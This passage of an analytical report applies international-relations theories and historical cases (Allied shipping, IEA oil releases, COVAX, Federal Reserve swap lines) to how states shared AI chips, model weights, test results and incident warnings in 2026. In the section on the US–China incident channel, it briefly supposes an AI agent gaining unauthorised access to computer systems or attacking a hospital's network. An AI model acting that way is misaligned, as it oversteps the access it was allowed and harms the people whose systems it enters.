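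The dates deserve little weight because Gan chose the payoffs as illustrations. Deterrence works only on average in this model, since a secret advance still succeeds 68% of the time at the minimum level of monitoring. A government that wanted a 90% chance of timely detection at the start would have to pay about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement. The most that either country would pay gives a 49% chance. The monitoring cost also excludes the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which could be a stronger objection than the expense.

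The result also depends on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. The game uses milder risks than the takeoff scenario it is based on. With the scenario's 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather wait than respond to cheating by restarting, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The agreement could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the agreement would last 0.1 months at the original monitoring cost.

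*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that no company or country can slow the others alone, and that one that pauses could lose years of work without making the world safer. In Gan's model, however, a leading country could pause alone for 12 months without losing its lead, which would cut the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% if both countries paused. Those figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff. If the follower's development remains dangerous, a pause by the leader alone reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%.

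*Who Can Say No?* also stresses the money that depends on fast progress. In the eleven months to August 2026, Anthropic alone signed compute agreements that The Information estimated were worth up to $517 billion. Idle or underused chips make mutual restraint less valuable, which lowers *R* in the repeated exchange. Lowering *R* from 3 to 2 raises the threshold for δ from 0.5 to 0.75, the same increase that the crisis caused.

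### Leaders and chokepoints

One powerful state can sometimes supply a shared good without exchanging promises with others. Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so severe partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Scholars later called this idea hegemonic stability theory.

A leader will act alone when its own benefit exceeds the full cost. Suppose a secure test network costs 10 units and is worth 12 to the United States and 4 to each of five allies. The United States will build it even if the allies pay nothing. If its own benefit falls to 8, it will build the network only if the allies contribute at least 2, even though the network is still worth 28 to the group.

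A leader would also lose less by lending compute than its allies would gain. If the leader has 75 units and an ally has 2, a loan of 1 unit takes 1.3% of the leader's supply and increases the ally's by half. Hegemonic stability theory therefore predicts that sharing will be easiest while one state is far ahead. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane argued that institutions can sustain cooperation after the leader declines, because members find it easier to keep existing rules than to negotiate new ones.

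A leader can also use its position to coerce others, as Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, such as the SWIFT system for messages between banks. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require domestic laws and agencies that allow the state to use the hub.

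The United States has authority over Nvidia, the large cloud companies and the developers of restricted models. It used this authority as a chokepoint in June 2026, when it ordered the suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models. It could also gather information from servers that process other governments' requests (the panopticon effect), which is one reason for an agency such as India's CERT-In to withhold sensitive data.

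Using a chokepoint encourages others to find alternatives. Suppose a cut-off gains the hub state 10 units immediately but leaves it with 2 fewer units of influence in every later year. With a discount factor δ of 0.75, the future loss is worth 2 × 3 = 6, so the state imposes the cut-off. With δ at 0.9, the loss is worth 18, so it does not. Unlike Grieco's theory, this one predicts pressure on allies as well as rivals, since an ally that depends on the hub may be easier to influence than a rival that has already built its own alternative.

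### Best single efforts and weakest members

Governments' incentives also depend on how their efforts combine. Jack Hirshleifer, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), described an island where each resident builds a sea wall along their own land, so the lowest wall determines whether the island floods. But when several anti-missile batteries defend a city against one missile, a single accurate shot is enough. Scott Barrett applied the distinction to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but eradicating a disease requires every country to eliminate it.

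If *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ are the members' efforts, the group's protection is

- max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) for a good that depends on the best single effort;
- min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) for a good limited by the weakest member;
- *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ for a good that depends on the total.

Testing and patching include tasks of each kind.

| Task | What limits the result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a particular flaw in widely used software | Best single effort | One correct report is enough |
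| Writing the patch | Best single effort | Everyone can copy it |
| Building a simulated network for tests | Best single effort, if the owner shares it | Other teams can run the same software |
| Testing all new models in time | Total effort | Each team can take different models |
| Keeping a flaw secret until a patch exists | Weakest member | One leak informs attackers |
| Installing a patch on connected networks | Weakest member | Attackers can enter through an unpatched system |
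| Guarding several copies of the same weights | Mostly the weakest member | Thieves need only one copy |

When a task depends on the best single effort, the main danger is that everyone waits for someone else to pay for it. This could happen with a shared test network like AISI's Zero Energy. Governments may also duplicate work that one of them could do alone. In testing, such duplication is useful mainly if their methods differ.

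When a group is only as safe as its weakest member, a government gains nothing by waiting for others to act, because it is exposed if it fails to patch its own systems. The usual problem is that some members lack money or skilled staff, which gives richer members a selfish reason to help them. Suppose three countries share a power grid and have patched 90%, 90% and 40% of their control systems. If attackers can always find the weakest country, all three would be safer if a rich country spent money raising the poor country from 40% to 60%, but would gain nothing if it spent the same amount going from 90% to 95% itself.

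Real systems are rarely this extreme. Suppose a model's weights are stored in five data centres, four with a 1% annual risk of theft and one with a 10% risk. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 13.5%. Making the first four perfectly secure would reduce it only to 10%, while cutting the fifth's risk to 1% would reduce it to about 4.9%.

Connected networks may not be enough to make rivals help each other. Suppose one state warns another about a flaw. The recipient gains 3 units of security. The sender gains 2, because criminals can no longer launch attacks from the recipient's machines, but loses 1 by giving up a way to spy on the recipient. The sender's net gain is 1, which is 2 less than the recipient's, so by Grieco's formula it stays silent when *k* exceeds 0.5. If the flaw were useless for spying, the sender would gain 2 and stay silent only when *k* exceeded 2. Warnings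 between rivals should therefore be more common for flaws that mainly help criminals than for flaws in government systems.

### Whether middle powers should act together

Most countries neither lead in AI nor closely rival a country that does. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that previous cyber crises show these middle powers are stronger together. The theories above suggest this is because middle powers can pool resources to make up for what each lacks, and because they have more bargaining power as a group.

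Pooling helps most when members have different shortages. Suppose each evaluation needs 50,000 accelerator-hours and 4 evaluator-weeks. One country has 500,000 hours but only 4 weeks, so it can complete 1 evaluation. Another has 50,000 hours and 36 weeks, so it can also complete only 1. Together they have enough for 10. They would still need access to a model to test, so the gain is most certain for open-weight models.

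Countries can address the access problem by bargaining jointly. Suppose guaranteeing access during a crisis would cost a developer 3 units, while losing any one country's business would cost it 1. The developer can refuse a country that bargains alone. If five countries threaten to leave together, refusing would cost it 5, so it agrees. But the developer could offer three of them a private deal and then refuse the other two, whose departure would cost it only 2. The five countries therefore also have to sustain cooperation among themselves in a repeated exchange, where *T* is the value of a separate deal. The US government could also forbid the developer to give the guarantee, and would need a separate reason to allow it.

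*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives an idea of who might join. Its sample ranges from Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom to Kenya and Peru, and includes the European Union. Fourteen of the twenty belong to the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, and sixteen support the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative to develop common rules for advanced AI. These forums give members regular contact, which should raise δ, but discussing rules is much easier than lending chips in a shortage.

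The group would also have a chokepoint in Taiwan's chip factories, but Taiwan would probably not use it against the United States because it relies on American military support. The other members' interests differ too. Britain could lose AISI's early access to American models by demanding more, while a country without a safety institute has little to lose. Smaller coalitions of countries with similar interests, such as one that runs a joint testing team, seem more likely to last than one bloc of twenty.

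### Predictions

The theories all predict that rivals will not give each other the weights of their best models, so evidence of this does not help us choose between them. A chip shortage among allies would be a better test, because the predictions differ. The theory of repeated exchange predicts that monitored agreements will survive if members still value future sharing. Hegemonic stability theory predicts that the leading state will help allies from its own supply, while weaponized interdependence predicts that it will attach conditions. A government's stated reason for refusing to share is weak evidence, because governments often describe a wish for leverage as a security concern. It is harder for them to disguise what they share, with whom and on what terms.

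| Theory | Between | Chips | Weights | Test results | Vulnerability warnings | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated exchange with institutions | Allies | Sharing under monitored, long-term agreements | Mostly access through servers | Regular exchange | Regular exchange | Monitored agreements fail in a crisis as often as informal promises |
| Repeated exchange with institutions | Rivals | Limited sales with inspections | No sharing | Narrow exchanges that both can check | Mutual warnings about shared dangers | Rivals refuse exchanges that are cheap, easy to check and useful to both |
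| Relative gains | Allies | Sales with few limits | Very few copies | Sharing in most cases | Sharing in most cases | States refuse allies as often as rivals |
| Relative gains | Rivals | Refusal, even at a cost to the seller | Refusal | Only results that help both about equally | Silence about flaws useful for spying | A state accepts a rival's larger gain in a military good without compensation |
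| Hegemonic stability | Allies | Loans from the leader's supply | Leader runs the model for allies | Leader pays for tests and shares results | Early warnings from the leader | Leader withholds help that would benefit it more than it costs, or small states share widely without a leader |
| Hegemonic stability | Rivals | No help | No help | Leader publishes results that make it safer | Leader warns rivals whose weak systems endanger it | Leader stays silent when a warning would clearly make it safer |
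| Weaponized interdependence | Allies | Supply with political conditions | Access that the hub state can withdraw | Hub state collects more than it shares | Hub state learns of flaws first | Hub state gives up control freely, or allies seek no alternatives after a cut-off |
| Weaponized interdependence | Rivals | Cut-off | Cut-off | No sharing | Hub state keeps useful flaws secret | Hub state keeps supplying a rival although it could legally stop and would gain by it |
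| Best single effort and weakest member | Allies | No specific prediction | Few copies, or help for the least secure site | One strong team tests and others use its results | Best finder warns everyone, and rich states help poor ones to patch | Rich states ignore a weak ally that endangers them |
| Best single effort and weakest member | Rivals | No specific prediction | No shared copies | Each uses what the other publishes | Help only where networks connect the two | Rivals help each other as much where no connection exists |

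## How states shared scarce goods in earlier emergencies and in 2026

Four earlier cases partly test these predictions. Governments shared merchant ships in the First World War, oil since the 1970s, vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic and US dollars in the financial crises of 2008 and 2020. Ships, oil and vaccine doses are rival goods, like AI chips. Dollars are more like model weights, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can create more of them at almost no cost.

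### Allied shipping in 1917 and 1918

German submarines sank more than 850,000 gross tons of shipping in April 1917. Britain, France and Italy needed the remaining ships to import food, coal and munitions. The United States, which had just entered the war, needed ships to carry an army to Europe. At a conference in Paris late that year, the Allies agreed to create the Allied Maritime Transport Council. The council first met on 11–14 March 1918, according to the diplomatic papers in the Office of the Historian's *Representation of the United States on the Allied Maritime Transport Council*.

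The Council owned no ships, and each government kept command of its own, so ministers had to agree on how to divide the shipping each time. In April the Council recommended setting up programme committees, each responsible for one kind of import. A committee combined the Allies' requests, questioned them and drew up a single programme. Officials then compared the total with the ships available. If the total was too large, ministers decided what to cut, and each government then redirected its own ships.

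Suppose the committees approved imports of 12 million tons for Britain, 8 million for France and 5 million for Italy, but the ships could carry only 20 million. Cutting every request by a fifth would give the three countries 9.6, 6.4 and 4 million tons. Ministers could instead cut timber before wheat, and a country that had asked mainly for timber would then lose more. Sir Joseph Maclay, the British shipping minister, preferred to have Allied representatives in London agree in this way on which needs were most urgent, rather than divide the ships as a competing proposal suggested.

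The Council could also save ships by changing routes. One of its first problems was supplying Italy with coal, which came from Britain by a long sea voyage. The solution, which no government could have arranged alone, was for France to send Italy coal by rail from its southern mines and for British ships to replace that coal at nearer French ports. If a round trip to Italy took 30 days and one to France took 10, the same ships could carry three times as much coal.

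Later in 1918 the Council extended the system from cereals to all food, and divided the ships by ratios that an Allied food council recommended. Britain had owned about 40% of the world's steamships before the war, and much of the shared tonnage was British. The British representatives agreed provisionally, on condition that France and Italy made satisfactory shipping arrangements with Britain, according to a record published by the Office of the Historian.

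The United States took part more selectively. Stevens (1918), an American representative on the Council, reported to Washington that Britain, France and Italy had agreed to divide the neutral ships they chartered into equal thirds and let the Council direct their use. The United States had a separate agreement with Britain to split chartered neutral ships equally. It refused to join a wider scheme when France objected to that split.

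The Council also did not scrutinise American import programmes until the autumn. The Office of the Historian's *Third meeting of the Allied Maritime Transport Council, August 29–30* shows that the Allies asked for them in August and that the US Secretary of War agreed around the start of October. The Council then gave the US Army more ships at the expense of European imports. As late as 28 October, two weeks before the war ended, Stevens and Rublee (1918) told Washington that new estimates of American needs had "a most important bearing on the shipping situation".

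The Allies left out Germany. 1914-1918-online's *Sea Transport and Supply* describes how they had driven its merchant ships from the oceans early in the war. Neutral countries supplied ships but had no vote. In March 1918, Britain and the United States took over Dutch ships in British and American ports. European civilians bore part of the burden of giving the American army priority.

The Council's record supports the prediction that allies share more when an institution gives them reliable information about one another's needs. It also shows the influence of whoever holds the scarcest resource. Britain could set conditions because it had the ships, while the United States used its supply of fresh troops to postpone scrutiny. The shared danger mattered at least as much as the institution. After the war, Herbert Hoover, who ran the US Food Administration, rejected continued Allied control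 over American supplies, and the Council closed in April 1919. In the repeated-exchange model, the end of the war raised the threshold for sharing and shortened the arrangement's expected future.

### Oil stocks and the sharing formula

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after Arab exporters cut supplies to some of them. Each member must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. Canada, Mexico and Norway are exempt because they are net exporters.

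The founding treaty also contains a formula for sharing oil when members as a group lose at least 7% of their normal supply. *Status of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes the members' duties to hold reserves, share supplies and reduce demand by 7 to 10%. The 7% reduction applies to losses from 7% up to 12%. A separate provision covers a single member that loses more than 7% when the group as a whole does not.

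Let *C* be a member's normal consumption, *N* its normal net imports and *G* the shortfall that remains for the whole group after demand falls by 7%. The amount of supply that the member may keep or claim is

0.93*C* − *G* × *N*/(the group's total *N*).

The second term is the oil the member must draw from its own reserves. Because the stock obligation depends on net imports, large importers draw more. A member whose production and imports exceed its supply right gives up the difference, and a member with less than its supply right receives oil.

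The table shows an invented group of three countries that normally consume 20 million barrels a day. A disruption removes 2 million barrels, or 10%, mostly from country B's imports.

| Million barrels a day | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Normal net imports | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Supply during the disruption | 9.8 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 18 |
| Consumption after a 7% reduction | 9.3 | 5.58 | 3.72 | 18.6 |
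| Drawn from own reserves | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Supply right | 9.1 | 5.28 | 3.62 | 18 |
| Oil received from other members | −0.7 | +0.88 | −0.18 | 0 |

B ends up with 4.4 + 0.88 + 0.3 = 5.58 million barrels a day, which is 93% of its normal consumption. A and C also end up with 93% of theirs. This requires A to cut its own consumption and send away oil it already has.

Members have preferred to release stocks, agreeing on a total and dividing it in proportion to consumption. If the three countries released 2 million barrels a day, A would supply 1 million, B 0.6 million and C 0.4 million. This would replace the group's whole loss, but B would still be 1 million barrels a day short of normal consumption, while A would have a surplus of 0.8 million and C 0.2 million. B could buy that surplus at the market price, whereas the formula would have required A and C to send it. All three would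 also use up their stocks faster.

Governments find this easier because they keep control of their stocks, earn money by selling them and do not have to order companies to redirect cargoes. The formula, by contrast, requires accurate figures for every member. In the early 1980s, GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency* criticised errors in the data, a misleading picture of the emergency stocks and the lack of a comprehensive way to settle price disputes. The 7% trigger was also too rigid for smaller shortages that could still do serious damage. Through decisions in 1981 and 1984, the agency's governing board created a more flexible procedure that did not depend on the trigger.

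The oil shortage of 2026 was large enough to test the formal system. A war with Iran began on 28 February and stopped most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. The IEA estimated that world markets had lost about 15 million barrels of crude a day, according to Eastern Eye's *IEA orders record oil reserve release as Hormuz disruption rattles global markets*. IEA members consume about 45 million barrels a day, so a loss of about 3.2 million a day would trigger the system. Members would have exceeded that if they had borne only a quarter of the world's loss.

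On 11 March, the IEA's 32 members agreed unanimously to release 400 million barrels of oil, more than twice the previous record, according to ARY News' *IEA to launch largest-ever release of oil reserves* (2026). This was enough to replace the lost supply for about 27 days. The decisions reported from March to October concerned stocks, and none included transfers under the formula.

Britain pledged 13.5 million barrels and Germany about 19.5 million, both close to their shares of IEA members' consumption. Japan pledged around 80 million, or 20% of the total, although it accounts for only about 7% of consumption. It announced its release before the IEA had decided, citing its exceptional dependence on Middle Eastern oil, according to Ada Derana's *IEA agrees to release 400 million barrels of oil* (2026). Japan's large contribution was therefore partly a way to protect its own supply.

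By 15 October, members had released about 330 million barrels and planned to release about 100 million more, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). This would exceed their pledge, which supports the theory of repeated exchange. But the releases averaged only about 1.5 million barrels a day over seven months, a tenth of the loss estimated in March. Each government had also chosen its own timetable, and the agreement committed members to an outcome that most of them already wanted.

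Countries outside the IEA had no right to this oil, though those that could afford it benefited from the extra supply on the world market. The agency's partners, including China and India, can discuss emergencies with it, and it may ask them not to add to their stocks during a release.

A reserve of compute could use the same division by consumption, but governments could not stockpile it like oil, because unused accelerator-hours can't be stored. Members of a compute pool would have to promise machines during the crisis itself, when A's position in the formula is the more realistic one.

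### Vaccine purchases and export bans

COVAX, the vaccine-sharing facility, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. In September 2021 it cut its forecast to about 1.4 billion, and it delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022. It had delivered nearly 2 billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023, two years after its original deadline. The delay mostly affected poorer countries, which had few other suppliers.

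Rich countries bought COVID-19 vaccines first. In *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access*, So and Woo (2020) counted about 7.5 billion doses that buyers had reserved by mid-November 2020. High-income countries had 14% of the world's population but had reserved 51% of the doses, more than six times as many per person as the rest of the world. COVAX had a rule for dividing doses among its members, but manufacturers' contracts determined how doses were split between COVAX and other buyers. Governments with their own budgets were signing these contracts while COVAX was still raising money.

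Export controls then reduced the supply from the contracts COVAX did have. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer. In spring 2021 India faced a severe wave of infections and stopped most exports. In May, UNICEF, which delivered the vaccines, estimated that COVAX would be 140 million doses short by the end of the month. India resumed deliveries to COVAX in November.

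Restrictions also affected wealthy, friendly countries. From January 2021, companies in the European Union needed permission to export vaccines, although the EU exempted deliveries to many poorer countries through COVAX. In March, Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The United States used priority orders under the Defense Production Act and kept nearly all its early production at home. It lent Mexico and Canada about 4 million doses of a vaccine that American regulators had not yet authorised, so the loan took no doses from Americans at the time.

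Relative gains explain little of this. Most of the countries left waiting posed no threat to the United States, the EU or India, and Australia was a close partner of the first two. Governments held doses back because their own citizens needed them. In the notation of the repeated exchange, a wave of infections raised *T*, the value of keeping one's own supply, while members that defected from COVAX stood to lose few future benefits. Rich countries shared more after they had vaccinated many of their own people and needed the remaining doses less.

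The richest states were less generous in the first half of 2021 than hegemonic stability theory predicted. A defender of the theory could answer that these states valued protecting themselves more than slowing transmission abroad. COVAX is better evidence of what happens in a shortage than of ill will between states, and a sudden interruption of chip supplies from Taiwan would create a similar shortage. An ally promised compute could then find itself in Australia's position even if Washington had no quarrel with it.

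Copying Moderna's vaccine did not quickly solve the COVID-19 vaccine shortage. In early 2022 the South African company Afrigen made a small batch of a vaccine based on Moderna's published genetic sequence, without Moderna's help. By then the worst of the shortage was over, and the vaccine still needed trials, approval and a factory.

### Federal Reserve swap lines

During the 2008 financial crisis, banks outside the United States could no longer renew the large dollar loans they had taken out. Their own central banks could create euros or yen for them, but not dollars. The Federal Reserve supplied dollars through swap lines, which are temporary currency exchanges between central banks.

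Suppose a euro is worth $1.25 and the European Central Bank asks for $10 billion. It gives the Federal Reserve €8 billion and receives the dollars, which it lends to European banks. On an agreed date, the two central banks reverse the exchange at the same rate, and the European Central Bank pays interest. If a European bank fails to repay, the European Central Bank bears the loss.

By the end of October 2008, fourteen central banks had swap lines with the Federal Reserve. The largest, such as those of the euro area, Britain, Japan and Switzerland, could eventually borrow without a fixed limit, while Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore could each borrow up to $30 billion. Total borrowing peaked at more than $580 billion that December. When markets froze again in March 2020, the Federal Reserve offered lines to the same fourteen central banks. Five had permanent lines with no preset limit,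 six received limits of $60 billion each, and three received limits of $30 billion each. Borrowing peaked at about $450 billion.

In 2008 the Federal Reserve gave dollar swap lines to Denmark, Norway and Sweden but turned down Iceland. China and India had none in 2008 or 2020. The Federal Reserve could create dollars at will, so it did not have to ration a limited supply. Lending still carried some risk, because repayment depended on the borrowing central bank, and lending too widely could have drawn opposition in Congress.

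*Selective Swap Arrangements and the Global Financial Crisis* (Aizenman and Pasricha, 2010) found that American banks' exposure was the most important factor in the Federal Reserve's choice of four emerging economies for dollar swap lines. A dollar shortage in Mexico or South Korea could have caused losses at American banks. Iceland's banking system had collapsed, but its failure threatened American banks much less.

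In 2020 the Federal Reserve also created a facility that let other foreign central banks exchange US government bonds for dollars overnight. The Federal Reserve held the bonds as security, so it could widen access without having to trust the borrower. Central banks with few such bonds gained little from the facility.

The swap lines fit hegemonic stability theory closely, because the leader supplied a good when its own benefit exceeded the cost. They fit weaponized interdependence less well. The Federal Reserve is a hub that other countries cannot easily avoid, and it chose which central banks received swap lines, but there is little evidence that it demanded political concessions in return. Exclusion still encouraged countries to seek alternatives. In the years after 2008, China signed swap agreements in its own currency with dozens of central banks, though these could not directly supply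 the dollars that banks needed.

Even if a model's weights are easy to copy, the number of governments that get a copy also depends on whom the developer trusts and what the developer's own government permits. The bond facility suggests that one way to widen access is to ask borrowers for a guarantee that does not depend on a political judgement about them. For a restricted model, the guarantee could be a data centre that outside inspectors had checked.

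### The US–China incident channel

Rivals seldom share chips or model weights, so they are most likely to exchange warnings. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced further talks and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that Beijing confirmed both on 26 September. The American text uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to AI.

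Neither the United States nor China said when their communication channel for AI incidents would start. They also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each would send, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement.

The specialists in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, the two governments could have chosen not to tell each other about an agent that broke into a company's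 network but damaged nothing.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system for companies to report incidents. The reporting laws in California and New York would provide only part of that system, because California's general deadline is long and New York's definition of an incident is narrow. The channel would also need technical staff, possibly from the safety institutes, which are already short of evaluators.

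Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rivals can share general methods more easily than most things because these methods reveal little about a particular model. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented American chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

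After the meeting, Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action that used AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump promised "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reported. Neither report mentions the incident channel.

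By early December 2026, neither government had publicly announced that the channel was operating or that anyone had used it, so it appeared to be an agreement in principle. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the September summit's modest results might be close to the most the US-China relationship could support, because China was near enough to the United States to believe it could catch up. Trump expressed the same rivalry on 20 November when he said "Whoever wins SI wins", which Global Times reported, citing CBS News, in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A leader who believes that has reason to care a lot about relative gains, but he can still want to hear about an accidental attack in time to stop it.

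### Comparing the theories with the decisions of 2026

Most of the year's AI decisions fit more than one theory. The table lists the decisions relevant to the predictions, including several that can't be used to distinguish between the theories.

| Decision or outcome | Fits | Harder to explain with |
|---|---|---|
| The June order barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, including citizens of allies | Weaponized interdependence | Relative gains |
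| Washington dropped its request to keep new models from AISI within weeks | Repeated exchange; hegemonic stability | Weaponized interdependence, unless Britain made a private concession |
| NATO and India later used restricted models through developers' servers | All four theories about power and exchange | None |
| The United States gave no government a copy of a restricted model's weights, as far as is publicly known | All four | None |
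| Germany and Japan could generally buy top chips without a licence, while China could not | Relative gains; weaponized interdependence | None |
| China could buy H200 chips for a fee and within a limit | Repeated exchange; relative gains with compensation | Relative gains in its strictest form |
| The United States and China agreed on an incident channel but had not visibly started it | Repeated exchange; relative gains | None |

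The June order is the clearest evidence against relative gains as a complete explanation. Grieco expected states to worry less about allies' gains, yet the order treated a British bank and a Chinese company alike. Weaponized interdependence predicts that a hub state will sometimes cut off allies to gain information or leverage, but no public evidence shows that Washington asked allies for anything in return. The order may well have cut off allies simply because officials were acting quickly on a security report and had no procedure for exempting them.

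The theories differ more clearly over how long restrictions last. The government lifted the June controls after 18 days, and the Telegraph reported the reversal over AISI 17 days after the request became public. American controls on selling the best chips to China date from October 2022. Allies therefore faced sudden but short restrictions, while China, a rival, faced long ones. This pattern supports the theories of relative gains and repeated exchange. Britain also had AISI's evaluators to offer in exchange, though the reversal does not show whether that mattered.

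Even a short restriction of seventeen days uses up between 8% and 14% of a lead of four to seven months. CERT-In's caution with Mythos suggests that a user of a hub may protect itself without leaving the hub.

Washington allowed limited sales of H200 chips to China, although the strictest version of relative-gains theory predicts that it would refuse them even at a cost to American companies. The fee on those sales resembles the compensation Grieco describes, and selling an older chip preserves some of the American lead. Trump suggested that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an aggregator's account of a Fox News interview. Bessent said China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chip industry. If so, the chokepoint encouraged China to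 develop an alternative even while Washington allowed some sales.

The November rule for foreign data centres puts a burden on countries that are neither close allies nor rivals. Relative gains explain the aim of limiting China's access, but not why American owners should get easier terms than Malaysian ones if both operate equally secure sites. Weaponized interdependence explains the difference better, since American owners are easier for Washington to monitor and direct. Trump's statement that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad supports this explanation, although he made it at a press conference and it is not a published rule.

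If the incident channel started operating, how countries used it would test the theory of repeated exchange against that of relative gains. A warning that an AI agent had entered a hospital's network would fit both theories, because it protects the recipient and gives away no military advantage. A warning about a flaw that the sender could have used for spying would be strong evidence for repeated exchange. If one country learned of a serious attack and stayed silent although a warning would have done it no harm, its silence would be hard to explain under either theory, unless officials had failed to pass on the report.

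The AI case supports hegemonic stability theory less than the swap lines do. The Federal Reserve offered dollars on its own initiative and at its own risk. In AI, private developers supplied most of the foreign access, often for payment, while the government mainly permitted, delayed or stopped it. Developers' desire for customers is therefore enough to explain why NATO and India got access. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is better evidence of sharing between states, but the model was Chinese and neither country controlled it.

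### Weaknesses of the test

Four historical cases are too few to decide among this many theories. In all four, governments or central banks created some arrangement for sharing. Emergencies in which nobody tried to share leave fewer records, so the sample probably makes cooperation look more common than it is. The shipping council's members had a common enemy, which a chip shortage would not provide, and central banks could act more independently than most ministries.

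Anyone who applies the theories to these events already knows the outcomes. Explaining the June order as an exercise of power and the British reversal as a benefit of repeated exchange is therefore less impressive than predicting in advance which would happen. The theories also treat a state as one decision-maker, but American policy may depend partly on which department wins an argument. Bessent publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over how far to restrict chip sales to China.

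The evidence for 2026 varies in quality. The chip rules are public, and Anthropic acknowledged both the June order and its end. But only unnamed people explained the request about AISI and the objections to wider access to Mythos in April, so neither episode can show whether Washington cared most about compute, security or control. The agreements' secret terms could also change the scoring, especially if Britain or India gave something in return for access.

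The next test could be better because researchers can specify beforehand which results to look for. They could record the date on which each government learns of a serious AI incident in the other's territory, and whether it learns first through the channel or from the press. In a chip shortage, they could compare how much each buyer ordered with how much it received, separately for allies, rivals and American companies.
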